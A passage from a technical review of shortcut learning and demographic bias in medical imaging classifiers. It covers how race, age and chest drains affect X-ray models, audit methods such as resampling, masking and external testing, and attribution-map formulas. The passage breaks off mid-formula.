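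The disease network also started from weights trained on everyday photographs, so training it on disease seems to have neither added nor removed much information about race. This makes it less likely that the network learned to encode race because race helped with diagnosis, although its last layer could still use the race information that was there from the start.

### Resampling the test patients

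A classifier can have different error rates for different racial groups without using race. Suppose it wrongly calls 30% of young sick patients healthy and 15% of old ones, whatever their race. It will then miss 22.5% of sick patients in a racial group where half of them are young, and 18% in a group where a fifth are young.

Black patients in CheXpert are on average 5 to 8 years younger than White and Asian patients. In MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, 38% of the X-rays of Black patients are labelled "no finding", compared with 29% for White patients. Glocker and colleagues corrected for such differences by resampling the test sets, with replacement, so that the racial groups matched in size, age and disease prevalence. They kept the same classifier and the same threshold, which they had set so that the classifier would call 20% of all sick patients healthy.

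| Share of sick patients called healthy | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, original test set | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| CheXpert, resampled | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| MIMIC-CXR, original test set | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| MIMIC-CXR, resampled | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

Most of the disparity disappeared. It had also stayed about the same when the group tested each dataset with the network trained on the other dataset, which again suggests that the disparity comes from the mix of test patients. This second check is weaker because the two American hospitals may share some biases.

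Resampling identifies the source of a disparity but doesn't help the patients affected. The classifier would still have called a quarter of the sick Black patients in the original Boston test set healthy.

The differences persisted for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). In the resampled CheXpert data, the classifier detected 72% of effusions in Black patients, compared with 78% in White and 80% in Asian patients, and its AUROC was lowest for Black patients (0.85, against 0.87 and 0.88). In MIMIC-CXR, its sensitivity and false-positive rate were both lower for Black than for White patients, while its AUROC was slightly higher. The classifier gave Black patients lower scores overall in that dataset, but it was no worse at distinguishing those with an effusion from those without.

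### Multitask training and the feature space

To test whether race explained the remaining differences, the group trained a network with one backbone and separate final layers for disease, sex and race. If race or sex helped with diagnosis, training on those labels should have improved it, but the AUROC for disease hardly changed (0.86, compared with 0.87 without those labels, for "no finding" in CheXpert).

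The ordinary disease network encoded race and sex much less strongly than it could have. The frozen-backbone test's average AUROC on this network was about 0.17 lower for race and 0.07 lower for sex than the multitask network's. If the ordinary network had already encoded race so well that the labels added nothing, the two scores for race should have been about the same.

The last step was to examine the features themselves with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the 1,024 features vary most across patients, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. In the ordinary network, the first direction separated sick from healthy patients. The distributions for men and women along this direction did not differ significantly, nor did those for Black and White patients (p = 0.42), though those for Asian and Black patients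 differed slightly (p = 0.019). In the multitask network, the first direction mainly reflected sex, the second disease, and the third and fourth race.

Glocker and colleagues took this as a sign that race and disease are largely unrelated in the network's output. The evidence is only suggestive, because principal components are always at right angles to each other and the last layer can use several of them at once. The network's scores for pleural effusion did differ between Black and White patients (p = 0.00025). The researchers found no strong evidence that the classifier used race, and warned that their visual inspection could miss weak effects.

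The same inspection gave a more worrying result for a proprietary chest X-ray foundation model, a general network whose features other developers can build on. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, compared racial groups and sexes along the three main directions. Ten of 12 comparisons showed significant differences, against 4 of 12 for the ordinary disease network. Measured by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, classifiers built on the foundation model also performed 10.7% to 11.6% below their own average on pleural effusion in Black patients, and 6.8% to 7.8% below it on "no finding" in women. The differences in features and performance occurred together, but the study did not alter the features to see whether performance changed.

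### Shortcut testing

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, changed the amount of encoded information on purpose. They trained networks to detect pleural effusion and gave each a second final layer that predicts the patient's age. At each training step, the shared backbone's weights θ change according to

θ ← θ − η(∇L_disease + s·∇L_age)

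where η is the step size, and each gradient ∇L is the direction in which that task's error grows fastest. With s = 0, age has no influence on the backbone. A positive s pushes the backbone to encode age more strongly, and a negative s pushes it to encode age less. The group used 25 values of s and five random starting points for each, which gave 125 networks.

They took two measurements on every network. To measure age encoding, they froze the backbone, fitted a linear predictor of age and recorded its average error in years. The error was 6.4 years for a network trained solely to predict age, and 13.6 years for always guessing the average age. Ordinary effusion networks had an error of about 11.9 years, so they encoded some age information without being trained to.

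To measure unfairness, they fitted one logistic curve for how sensitivity changes with age and another for how the false-positive rate does, then averaged the absolute values of the two slopes. They call this average "separation", and a value of zero means that neither rate rises or falls steadily with age.

Finally, they computed the rank correlation ρ between the two measurements across the networks, leaving out any with an AUROC below 0.8 for the disease. A larger age error means the network encodes age more weakly, and a larger separation means it is less fair. If encoding age makes networks unfair, those with larger age errors should have smaller separation, so a shortcut produces a negative ρ.

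To check that the test responds to a shortcut, the group repeated it after dropping some patients from the training data to widen or remove the age difference between those with and without effusion.

| Training data | Age difference | Disease AUROC | ρ | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
| Balanced | about none | 0.883 | 0.116 | 0.218 |

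The correlation was strong where the researchers had planted a shortcut, weak in the original data, and absent where they had removed the age difference. The network most prone to the shortcut also had the highest AUROC, so a developer selecting by AUROC alone would have chosen it.

Encoding is a poor measure of use, as a further comparison shows. Brown and colleagues selected networks with age errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years, which a probe for age would have scored about the same. The 24 networks trained on the balanced data had an average disparity of 1.6% per decade of life, compared with 47% for the 43 trained on the biased data.

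The percentages are easy to misread because a logistic slope describes a change in odds, not in sensitivity. The group converted separation to a percentage with e^(10 × separation) − 1, so a separation of 0.0384 gives 47%. If sensitivity is 80%, the odds of detection are 4 to 1, and dividing them by 1.47 lowers sensitivity to about 73%, which is still a serious loss over ten years of age.

The method also detected a race shortcut in networks that diagnose cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) from CheXpert images. The correlation of 0.469 was positive because this time the group measured encoding by the AUROC for race, which rises as encoding gets stronger. Some of the retrained networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate. Glocker's result concerned other findings, so the two don't conflict, but an auditor who clears a classifier for one disease can't assume the same for another.

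### An unfair classifier without a detected shortcut

Brown and colleagues also tested how well a classifier of skin conditions detected acne. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the others, the classifier encoded age strongly, and it missed acne far more often in older patients. These are the usual warning signs of an age shortcut, but changing how strongly the classifier encoded age had no significant effect on fairness (ρ = −0.177, p = 0.075).

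The study reports a disparity of up to 53% per decade. That figure matches a fall in the odds, whereas the 47% for X-rays was a rise. Expressed as a rise, the worst acne network's disparity would be about 113%, so its performance was much less equal than the two published figures suggest.

This could also happen because acne looks different in older skin, because the training set contains too few older patients with acne, or because their labels are less reliable. Each of these causes calls for a remedy other than removing age information, such as collecting more examples.

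However, the contrast with the original X-ray data is less clear than the verdicts suggest. The two correlations, −0.177 and −0.224, are close, and one narrowly missed the usual significance level while the other passed it. The acne test detected no shortcut, but that doesn't establish that there is none.

### A family of models and the shipped one

Shortcut testing checks whether a training procedure, applied to certain data, tends to produce networks whose fairness depends on encoded age. Brown and colleagues state that it detects whether a shortcut is statistically present in the training setup but doesn't measure how strong the shortcut is. A hospital, however, buys one network with fixed weights. Even in the biased family, the correlation between age encoding and fairness was not perfect, and the group found in simulations that random starting points alone could change how strongly a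 network encodes the attribute.

An auditor can measure the shipped network's age encoding and error rates and compare them with those of the retrained networks. But the claim that its encoding causes its errors still depends on how the retrained networks behaved. Removing age information from a backbone may also remove signs of disease that resemble ageing, a problem Sharma also described for glaucoma.

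The approach needs the training data, the training code and enough computing power for more than a hundred runs, so usually only the developer can do it. Multitask training has the same requirements. Resampling needs only the shipped network's outputs and a well-documented test set, while the frozen-backbone test needs access to the network's features.

### Encoding, fairness gaps and new hospitals

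The largest study of the question seems at first to support treating encoding as a warning sign after all. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, covering four diagnostic tasks, four demographic attributes and six training methods. They measured the fairness gap as the difference between two groups' rates of missed disease. The largest gaps, between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100, reached 30 percentage points.

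Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly had larger gaps. The correlation between encoding strength and gap size was 0.82 for age on "no finding", 0.71 for race on effusion, and 0.59 for sex on pneumothorax. Yang and colleagues conclude that networks use demographic shortcuts.

The correlations are compatible with Brown's finding that encoding is a poor guide to fairness, because Yang's group compared networks trained on the same data, and the relation was also strong within Brown's biased data. Encoding may help to rank networks that share a training set, but no level of encoding is safe or unsafe in general. The correlations also don't prove that the networks use what they encode, since the networks differed in settings such as the learning rate, which could affect both encoding and error rates. The published p-values imply that each correlation rests on only a few dozen networks.

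Training methods for removing shortcuts worked well at the hospital that supplied the training data. For cardiomegaly, they closed a 20-percentage-point gap between age groups with little loss of AUROC. But for "no finding", the networks with smaller gaps had larger differences between groups in calibration (how well predicted risk matches the actual frequency of disease).

The fairness gains also did not reliably hold at other hospitals. Yang and colleagues tested the networks on X-rays from those hospitals, across 16 combinations of task and attribute. Networks that were more accurate at the first hospital were also more accurate elsewhere. The correlation between fairness at the first hospital and fairness elsewhere was 0.98 for effusion and age, but it was negative in five of the 16 combinations, meaning that networks that were fairer at the first hospital tended to be less fair elsewhere.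 One network trained on CheXpert wrongly labelled sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate. On X-rays from Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

The group compared ways for developers with data from only one hospital to choose a network. Choosing the network that encoded the attribute least gave smaller gaps at other hospitals, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the original hospital. The reported p-values are as low as 10⁻⁹⁴, which no rank test on 42 settings could produce. They seem to come from comparing bootstrap resamples of those settings, so they greatly overstate the evidence, although the advice may still be sound.

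### What work from 2026 changes

If encoding race caused the gaps in diagnostic AUROC between racial groups, reducing the encoding should narrow them. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) tested this by masking everything outside the lungs or cropping the image to them. On external data, the AUROC for predicting race fell from 0.623 to 0.566 with masking and to 0.593 with cropping. The average gap was 0.078 without either step, 0.079 with masking and 0.068 with cropping. Masking also lowered the diagnostic AUROC from 0.742 to 0.696.

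Kim and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they removed race from the features of foundation models. Race could be decoded with an AUROC of 0.83, but removing it lowered diagnostic AUROC by only 0.0015. Diagnostic AUROC differed between racial groups by 0.069 on average, at least 30 times the drop from removing race. The models that depended most and least on race did not have the largest and smallest gaps, respectively. The best predictor of how much a characteristic mattered was its statistical association with the finding among the hospital's patients, which accounted for about half of the variation.

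Age looks different in the erasure experiment by Askari and Golnari, where the underdiagnosis gap for patients under 40 fell by a large amount in BiomedCLIP, and from 0.136 to 0.101 in RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. BiomedCLIP's gap between Black and White patients fell from 0.095 to 0.044, but that estimate is too uncertain to count as a finding. Askari and Golnari erased sex, race and age together, so the experiment doesn't show whether erasing age alone would have produced the improvement. The erasure was also only linear, and a nonlinear probe could still recover sex from RAD-DINO with an AUROC of 0.994.

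*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026), a broader comparison, suggests that much of the disagreement comes from mixing two kinds of gap. The researchers fitted 117 chest X-ray classifiers to the features of nine public networks and gave each classifier one threshold for all patients. They tested the differences between racial groups within each of two hospitals.

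| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers with a significant race difference in AUROC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Classifiers with a significant race difference in false-positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median difference in false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding | 12 | 6 |

Both results can hold if one group's scores are shifted relative to the other's. For example, healthy patients in one group might score 1, 2 and 3, and sick patients 4 and 5, while every score in a second group is 2 points higher. The AUROC is 1.0 within each group because every sick patient scores above every healthy one in the same group. With a threshold of 3.5, the classifier flags no healthy patients in the first group and two of three in the second. Raising the second group's threshold to 5.5 removes these errors without retraining.

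The pattern also appeared when the group trained networks on racially balanced data, and even with a network that had random weights. Balancing the backbone's training data therefore doesn't reliably remove the pattern. For age, 64 of the 117 classifiers also differed in AUROC when the group compared patients within hospitals, and changing the threshold can't correct that difference.

These results change the likely remedy for racial gaps but do less to settle whether classifiers use race. In the example above, a classifier that added 2 points to the score of everyone in one group would be using group membership directly, and its AUROC within each group would still be perfect. But a shift could equally come from differences in illness or in how staff took the images. When the comparison was restricted to patients with the same hospital, X-ray view and age band, 88 of the 117 classifiers still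 had a significant difference in false positives, so those three factors don't fully explain the difference. Lotfinia and colleagues make no claim about the cause.

They also warn that a non-significant difference in AUROC does not prove equality. In MIMIC-CXR, the median difference between the best and worst racial groups was 0.060, but chance alone would produce about 0.046 because the smaller groups contain few patients with each finding. Kim's average gap of 0.069 comes from the same hospital and compares four groups, so much of it may also be noise.

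### When using age or sex is justified

Some dependence on age or sex is medically appropriate, because breast cancer is far more common in women and the risk of many diseases rises with age. Suppose a disease affects 10% of older patients and 2% of younger ones, and an image shows signs that are nine times as likely in patients with the disease as in those without. By Bayes' rule, the probability of disease is 50% for an older patient and about 16% for a younger one. A classifier that gives both patients the same score must misestimate the probability for at least one of them.

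In the same calculation, a classifier with a threshold of 30% flags the older patient but not the younger one, so it will miss more of the younger patients who have the disease. Accurate risks conflict with equal error rates whenever a disease is more common in one group than another. This probably explains why the networks with smaller gaps in Yang's study had worse calibration across groups.

Brown and colleagues therefore count an effect of age as a shortcut only if it makes the classifier less fair without considerably improving its performance. The user has to decide how much improvement is considerable. But they regard race as a social construct, so they think any use of it in diagnosis is likely to be a shortcut.

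Yang and colleagues say a classifier should depend on an attribute as much as that attribute truly affects the disease causally. This is hard to apply to race, because its effect may come through poverty or access to care and so vary between places and over time. They leave the decision to those who deploy the model. Glocker and colleagues add that treating patients fairly can sometimes require information about group membership. For example, a hospital can apply separate thresholds to different groups only if it knows which group each patient belongs to.

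Even a medically valid association can do harm when a classifier gives it too much weight. The classifier could miss breast cancer in men or melanoma in dark-skinned patients because these cancers are less common in those groups. Such patients are so few that missing them barely changes the overall AUROC, so a developer whose classifier relies on age or sex needs to report sensitivity for these atypical patients separately.

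## Finding shortcuts by subgroup comparison, masking and outside hospitals

Doctors can disagree about whether a classifier should use a patient's age, but using a chest drain to detect a pneumothorax is more clearly a shortcut. Doctors insert the drain after diagnosing the pneumothorax, so a model that relies on it is only repeating their diagnosis. An auditor can look for such shortcuts without access to the model's internals by comparing its performance on patients with and without the cue, masking part of the image, or testing the model at another hospital.

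### How a drain becomes a shortcut

Most X-ray collections still label a patient as positive for pneumothorax when doctors are already treating it. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021) examined X-rays of patients lying down at a Munich hospital and found chest tubes in 74.9% of the 677 with a pneumothorax on one side and 12.7% of the 2,302 without one. In this collection, finding a tube multiplies the odds of pneumothorax by about 5.9 (0.749 / 0.127), and finding no tube multiplies them by about 0.29 (0.251 / 0.873).

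A model may learn to detect a drain more easily than the disease, because a drain is often a bright line with sharp edges, while the edge of a collapsed lung can be faint. The drain also predicts the label well. A program that detected drains perfectly and nothing else would have an AUROC of (0.749 + 0.873) / 2 = 0.81 on the Munich X-rays. The established algorithms that Rueckel and colleagues tested, trained on public data without outlines of the pneumothorax, reached at most 0.778.

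Kina and Petersen (2026) point out in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* that a network that uses chest drains to predict pneumothorax is estimating risk correctly for its training data. They built a training set from CheXpert in which 75% of the patients with a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 25% of the others. If the two groups are equally large, the risk is 75% with a drain and 25% without one, so accurate scores must differ between patients with and without drains. Their network reached an AUROC of 0.995 on test patients who had both a drain and a pneumothorax or neither. On patients with only one of the two, its AUROC was 0.23, so it usually gave a higher score to a patient with a drain and no pneumothorax than to one with a pneumothorax and no drain.

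Kina and Petersen then adjusted the finished network's scores as if the disease were equally common with and without a drain. A simplified version divides the odds of disease by 3 for patients with a drain and multiplies them by 3 for the others. A score of 0.6 with a drain falls to 0.33, and a score of 0.4 without one rises to 0.67, which reverses their order. The adjustment changed the AUROCs of 0.23 and 0.995 to 0.73 each. The network had therefore encoded real signs of pneumothorax, although its scores depended too much on the drain. The test set had only 100 images, and the drain labels came from another network. Kina and Petersen kept only the images which that network labelled with the highest confidence, so conspicuous drains are probably over-represented.

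Other shortcuts come from how researchers assemble a dataset. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, found coloured calibration patches in 46% of the benign images in a public skin-lesion dataset and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones, so a classifier could label every image with a patch as benign and never be wrong about those images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists shortcuts that earlier studies found, based on the hospital that took a chest X-ray, the manufacturer of an MRI scanner, surgeons' marks on the skin, and the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray.

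### Comparing patients with and without the cue

The best-known evidence of the drain shortcut came from a review of one network's mistakes. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes how a radiologist reviewed the pneumothoraces that the network had missed, noticed that many of the patients had no drain, and then labelled drains throughout the test set. This is the network whose AUROC was 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without. Because 80% of the pneumothoraces had drains, its overall AUROC of 0.87 largely hid the failure. The network did worse on patients without drains, who most needed a diagnosis because an untreated pneumothorax can be life-threatening.

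Part of such a gap may reflect harder cases rather than a shortcut. In the same study, a network for detecting hip fractures found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones. An auditor therefore has to compare cases of similar difficulty.

The result also depends on which patients without the disease the auditor compares against. Suppose a model gives 3 points for a pneumothorax and 1 point otherwise, then adds 4 points if it detects a drain. The table shows the AUROC for each pairing.

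| | No pneumothorax, drain (score 5) | No pneumothorax, no drain (score 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain (score 7) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pneumothorax, no drain (score 3) | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Comparing patients only within each group gives AUROCs of 1.0 and hides the shortcut, as with the shifted scores of two racial groups. If both groups of pneumothorax patients are instead compared with the same set of patients without pneumothorax, half from each group, the AUROCs are 1.0 and 0.5.

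Rueckel and colleagues tested all these pairings and also recorded the size of each pneumothorax. One of their prototypes had an AUROC of 0.767 for pneumothoraces with tubes and 0.601 for those without. When only the patients without a pneumothorax had tubes, the prototype could not tell the two groups apart, whatever the size of the pneumothorax, so severity is unlikely to explain that result. A later prototype, trained on images on which annotators had outlined every pneumothorax, had AUROCs of 0.892 with tubes and 0.831 without. The outlines may have helped, but this prototype was also trained on X-rays from more hospitals.

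### Drains in MedCLIP, layer by layer

*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* examined MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and reports. The study froze the model's image encoder and attached 17 linear probes, one after each of the encoder's 16 blocks and one at the end. It trained each probe to detect pneumothorax in X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the same collection that Oakden-Rayner's group used. The last probe's AUROC was 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without. The pairing problem makes this small gap hard to interpret.

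These figures look much better than 0.940 and 0.770, but the two pairs are probably not directly comparable, because the MedCLIP study also divided the patients without a pneumothorax by whether they had a drain. If both subgroups had shared the same patients without the disease, the overall AUROC would be the weighted average of the two figures, 0.830, but the study reports 0.839. The small gap between the subgroups therefore doesn't show that MedCLIP is free of the shortcut. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) compared a group in which every pneumothorax patient had a drain with one in which none did. Five of six models, including MedCLIP, did better on the group with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on an adjusted measure of precision and sensitivity.

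The probes were also meant to show where in the network a shortcut appears. The method comes from *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025), which planted artificial shortcuts in training images. Noise spread over the whole image affected the early layers, while a small red square affected the later ones. The measure is a probe's confidence, the distance between its predicted probability and 0.5.

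In MedCLIP, confidence stayed low through the first 13 blocks for all four combinations of pneumothorax and drain. It then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for patients with a pneumothorax and stayed below 0.25 for the others. Among patients without a pneumothorax, it was higher for those with drains. The researchers consider this consistent with a localised shortcut such as a drain.

However, the largest split is between patients with and without the disease, and a network that recognised pneumothorax itself in its later layers would also produce that split. Confidence also measures only how far a probability is from 0.5. Probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 both have a confidence of 0.2, so the curves can't show whether drains pushed predictions for patients without the disease towards a false alarm. Plotting the average probability for each group would show this.

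The researchers repeated the test on PadChest, a Spanish X-ray collection, dividing patients by the make of machine. For an enlarged heart, the curves showed no sign of a shortcut. For pneumothorax, confidence rose early, as it had with planted noise, but one machine had only four positive test cases. Its images also had an "R" in the corner, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the machine's noise from that of the letter.

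The drain labels are doubtful. People had labelled drains only in the pneumothorax cases, and a network trained on those cases labelled the rest. It found drains in 10,494 of the 22,931 test images without a pneumothorax, or 46%. Rueckel and colleagues found tubes in only 12.7% of such X-rays, even though their patients were lying down and probably sicker. The MedCLIP researchers inspected five images and found that three labelled "no drain" contained a small drain. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but errors in both directions would mix the two subgroups and tend to hide a real gap.

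Subgroup comparison therefore needs reliable labels for both the cue and the disease, including in patients without the disease, and enough cases of the rare combinations of the two. It misses unlabelled cues. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) raises this objection about differences in image acquisition that clinical records leave out.

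Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the network's internal features to look for unlabelled subgroups. Among pneumothorax cases, drains appeared in 17% of those in a cluster with many errors and 84% of those in a cluster with few errors. The method found little on bone X-rays, and it needs access to the network's internal features.

### Masking the organ or the background

With masking, an auditor doesn't have to guess the cue in advance. If a model still detects a lung disease after the lungs have gone from the image, it must be using something else. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, tried this on 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest. They made five versions of the images:

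- the full image
- the image without the lungs, cut out along their outline
- the image without a rectangle around the lungs
- only the lungs, cut out along their outline
- only the rectangle around the lungs

They trained separate networks on each version to detect five conditions, and tested every network on all five versions. The rectangle matters because cutting along the lungs' outline leaves a hole in their shape, from which a network could still learn something about them.

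Networks trained and tested on images without the rectangle had AUROCs of at least 0.74 for every condition. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the X-ray view did worse, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.77. A radiology resident who examined images without the lungs found 2 of the 35 cases of disease, one of them an enlarged heart that was still visible. So the background contains diagnostic information that a trained doctor doesn't normally use.

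These results alone don't show that an ordinary network uses the background, since a network trained only on the background has to learn from it. A more relevant test is to train a network on full images and then mask parts of the images it is tested on. For all five conditions, networks tested this way did better with the lungs masked than with everything except the lungs masked. For most conditions, performance without the lungs fell sharply only when the researchers enlarged the mask to cover most of the image.

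The results with only the lungs visible are weaker evidence. These networks performed near or below chance for three conditions, but masking everything outside the lung outline also removes real evidence of disease. Fluid collects around the lungs, and an enlarged heart lies mostly between them. Leaving a larger area visible around the lungs restored most of the performance. Similarly, *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) found that tight lung masks lowered performance and looser ones partly restored it. A network trained on full images may also fail because it has never processed an image with large black areas.

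Sourget and colleagues ran the same test on 1,345 photographs of the retina, masking the optic disc, where doctors look for glaucoma. The table gives the AUROC for networks trained and tested on the same version of the images.

| Visible part of the image | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full image | 0.68 |
| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
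| Everything except the rectangle | 0.44 |

The networks performed best on the disc alone and close to chance without it, so they were using the right region. But doctors diagnose glaucoma partly from how much of the disc is taken up by its central hollow, the cup, and the size of the disc alone is not a sign of the disease. When the researchers slightly enlarged the visible region in the glaucoma images only, the network trained on discs used this difference in size to separate the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0.

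The experiment changed the size of the cut-out but not the anatomy of the disc. A network trained on cut-outs can measure the black border around them. Full photographs don't have this border, so a network trained on them might not depend on disc size. Masking can't show whether it does, because the correct feature and the wrong one are in the same place.

Masking needs an outline of the organ on every image, which software can often supply, and a clinician to judge where real evidence can appear. It misses shortcuts inside the organ. For example, a chest drain often crosses the lung, so an image of only the lungs may still show much of the drain. Masking is also poorly suited to scanner noise, which affects both the organ and the background.

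Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, tested for shortcuts of this kind by training new models on images whose pixels had been randomly shuffled, which destroys the anatomy but preserves the overall mix of light and dark. They did the equivalent for heart recordings, lung sounds and discharge notes. The models should have performed at chance, but their average AUROC was 0.73. The average fell to 0.52 on shuffled data from other hospitals, as expected if the models had learned local differences in equipment or settings. Some of the signal could still be medical, since fluid makes part of a chest X-ray whiter and shuffling preserves the added brightness.

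### Testing at another hospital

The models that Ong Ly's group trained on ordinary data had an average AUROC of 0.87 on held-out cases and 0.68 on outside data. The group proposes estimating outside performance by subtracting the shuffled model's advantage over chance from the held-out AUROC, which gives 0.87 − (0.73 − 0.5) = 0.64. This is close to the actual average of 0.68, but for one set of heart recordings the estimate was 0.52 and the true result was 0.70, so the estimate is a poor substitute for a test at another hospital.

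The classic example of such a test comes from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt the kind of detector that many groups were then reporting. Their first dataset combined 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, collected from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 NIH X-rays of patients without the disease. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of the lettering on the images, therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

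The detectors did well on held-out X-rays from the same dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on a second dataset, from Spain. Detectors trained on the Spanish data also did poorly on the first dataset, even though the Spanish positive and negative cases came from the same region. Simpler networks had the same problem. The drop on the Spanish data remained when the test counted patients there as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, which makes it less likely that a difference in labelling caused the drop.

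DeGrave and colleagues then tested a specific cue, the letters that mark the left or right side of the X-ray. They swapped these markers between an X-ray from a patient with COVID-19 and one from a patient without it. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the first patient and rose by an even larger factor for the second. At most 4 of 1,000 swaps of random patches had a larger effect. Markers of this style wouldn't indicate COVID-19 at other hospitals, so testing the model on X-rays from those hospitals can expose this shortcut.

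An outside test can't expose a shortcut that works at both hospitals. Suppose that at every hospital, 80% of patients with a disease and 30% of the others are too ill to stand, so staff X-ray them in bed. A model that detected only the bedside view would have an AUROC of (0.80 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.75 wherever it was tested. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the X-ray view well at new hospitals, and that patients' position differed between positive and negative cases in both of their datasets. They conclude that real signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of the detectors' performance. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how much of the performance at new hospitals came from shared shortcuts.

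The chest drain is a shared shortcut too, because hospitals everywhere use drains to treat pneumothorax. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained networks on 24,000 CheXpert images and tested them on both CheXpert and NIH X-rays. Every test compared 300 pneumothorax cases with 300 images that showed neither a pneumothorax nor a drain.

| Pneumothorax cases in the test | AUROC on CheXpert | AUROC on NIH X-rays |
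|---|---|---|
| Half with drains | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| All with drains | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| None with drains | 0.77 | 0.66 |

If every pneumothorax patient at the second hospital had a drain, the network would score 0.81 there, the same as in the mixed test on CheXpert. The developer could report no drop in performance, although the AUROC for untreated patients at that hospital was 0.66. A basic outside test requires only that both hospitals define diagnoses the same way, but the auditor would also have to label the drains in the second hospital's images to detect this failure.

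## Attribution maps as evidence of what drove a decision

Comparing patients with and without a chest drain requires someone to label the drains first, but an attribution map, also called a saliency map or heat map, needs no such labels. It scores each pixel or region of an image by its estimated contribution to the model's output, and software usually shows these scores as colours over the image. If the highest-scoring area in a pneumothorax case is the drain, an auditor has reason to suspect a shortcut. Different attribution methods can produce different maps for the same decision because they compute different things.

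### Gradients and contributions

The simplest map shows the gradient. If f(x) is the model's score for a diagnosis and x_i is the brightness of pixel i, the map's value at that pixel is

∂f/∂x_i

This is the rate at which the score rises as the pixel gets slightly brighter. Integrated gradients instead compares the image with a baseline image x̄, often a black one, and averages the gradient over a series of images that gradually change from the baseline into the real one:

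IG_i = (x_i − x̄_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x_i dα

The values for all pixels add up to f(x) − f(x̄), so the method divides the difference between the two scores among the pixels.

A feature's gradient and its contribution can be very different. Suppose a model's score is 4d + 2p, where d is 1 if the patient has a drain and 0 otherwise, and p is the width of the pneumothorax in centimetres. A patient with no drain and a pneumothorax 3 cm wide has a score of 6.

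| | Drain | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 |
| Contribution, compared with d = 0 and p = 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Contribution, compared with d = 0.5 and p = 1 | −2 | 4 |

The gradient is larger for the drain, although this patient doesn't have one. The pneumothorax accounts for the whole score when the baseline is zero, but the missing drain counts against the diagnosis when the baseline is an average patient. All three rows are correct, but they describe different comparisons, so a map means little unless the auditor knows the method and the baseline.

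Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide up the difference in score in another way. Imagine revealing the features to the model one at a time, with the rest held at the baseline. The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in the score when that feature appears, over every possible order:

φ_i = Σ_T [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] × [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)]

Here n is the number of features, T runs over the sets of features that could come before i, and v(T) is the score when the model has only the features in T. For a linear model, this gives the same result as integrated gradients. An image has too many pixels to try every order, so a family of methods called SHAP estimates the values from samples. LIME, another common method, hides random patches of the image and fits a linear model to the resulting scores.

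A feature can have a high Shapley value even if removing it wouldn't change the output. Suppose a model gives a score of 6 if it detects a drain, a pneumothorax or both, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both, whichever feature is added first raises the score by 6 and the other adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each feature has a Shapley value of 3. Removing the drain from this patient's image would leave the score at 6.

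Grad-CAM, the most common method in medical imaging, works on a coarse grid of features near the end of the network. In the DenseNet-121 that Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained on X-rays 320 pixels wide, the grid has 10 by 10 cells, each with 1,024 features. If A_k(u,v) is the value of feature k in one cell and the grid has H × W cells, then

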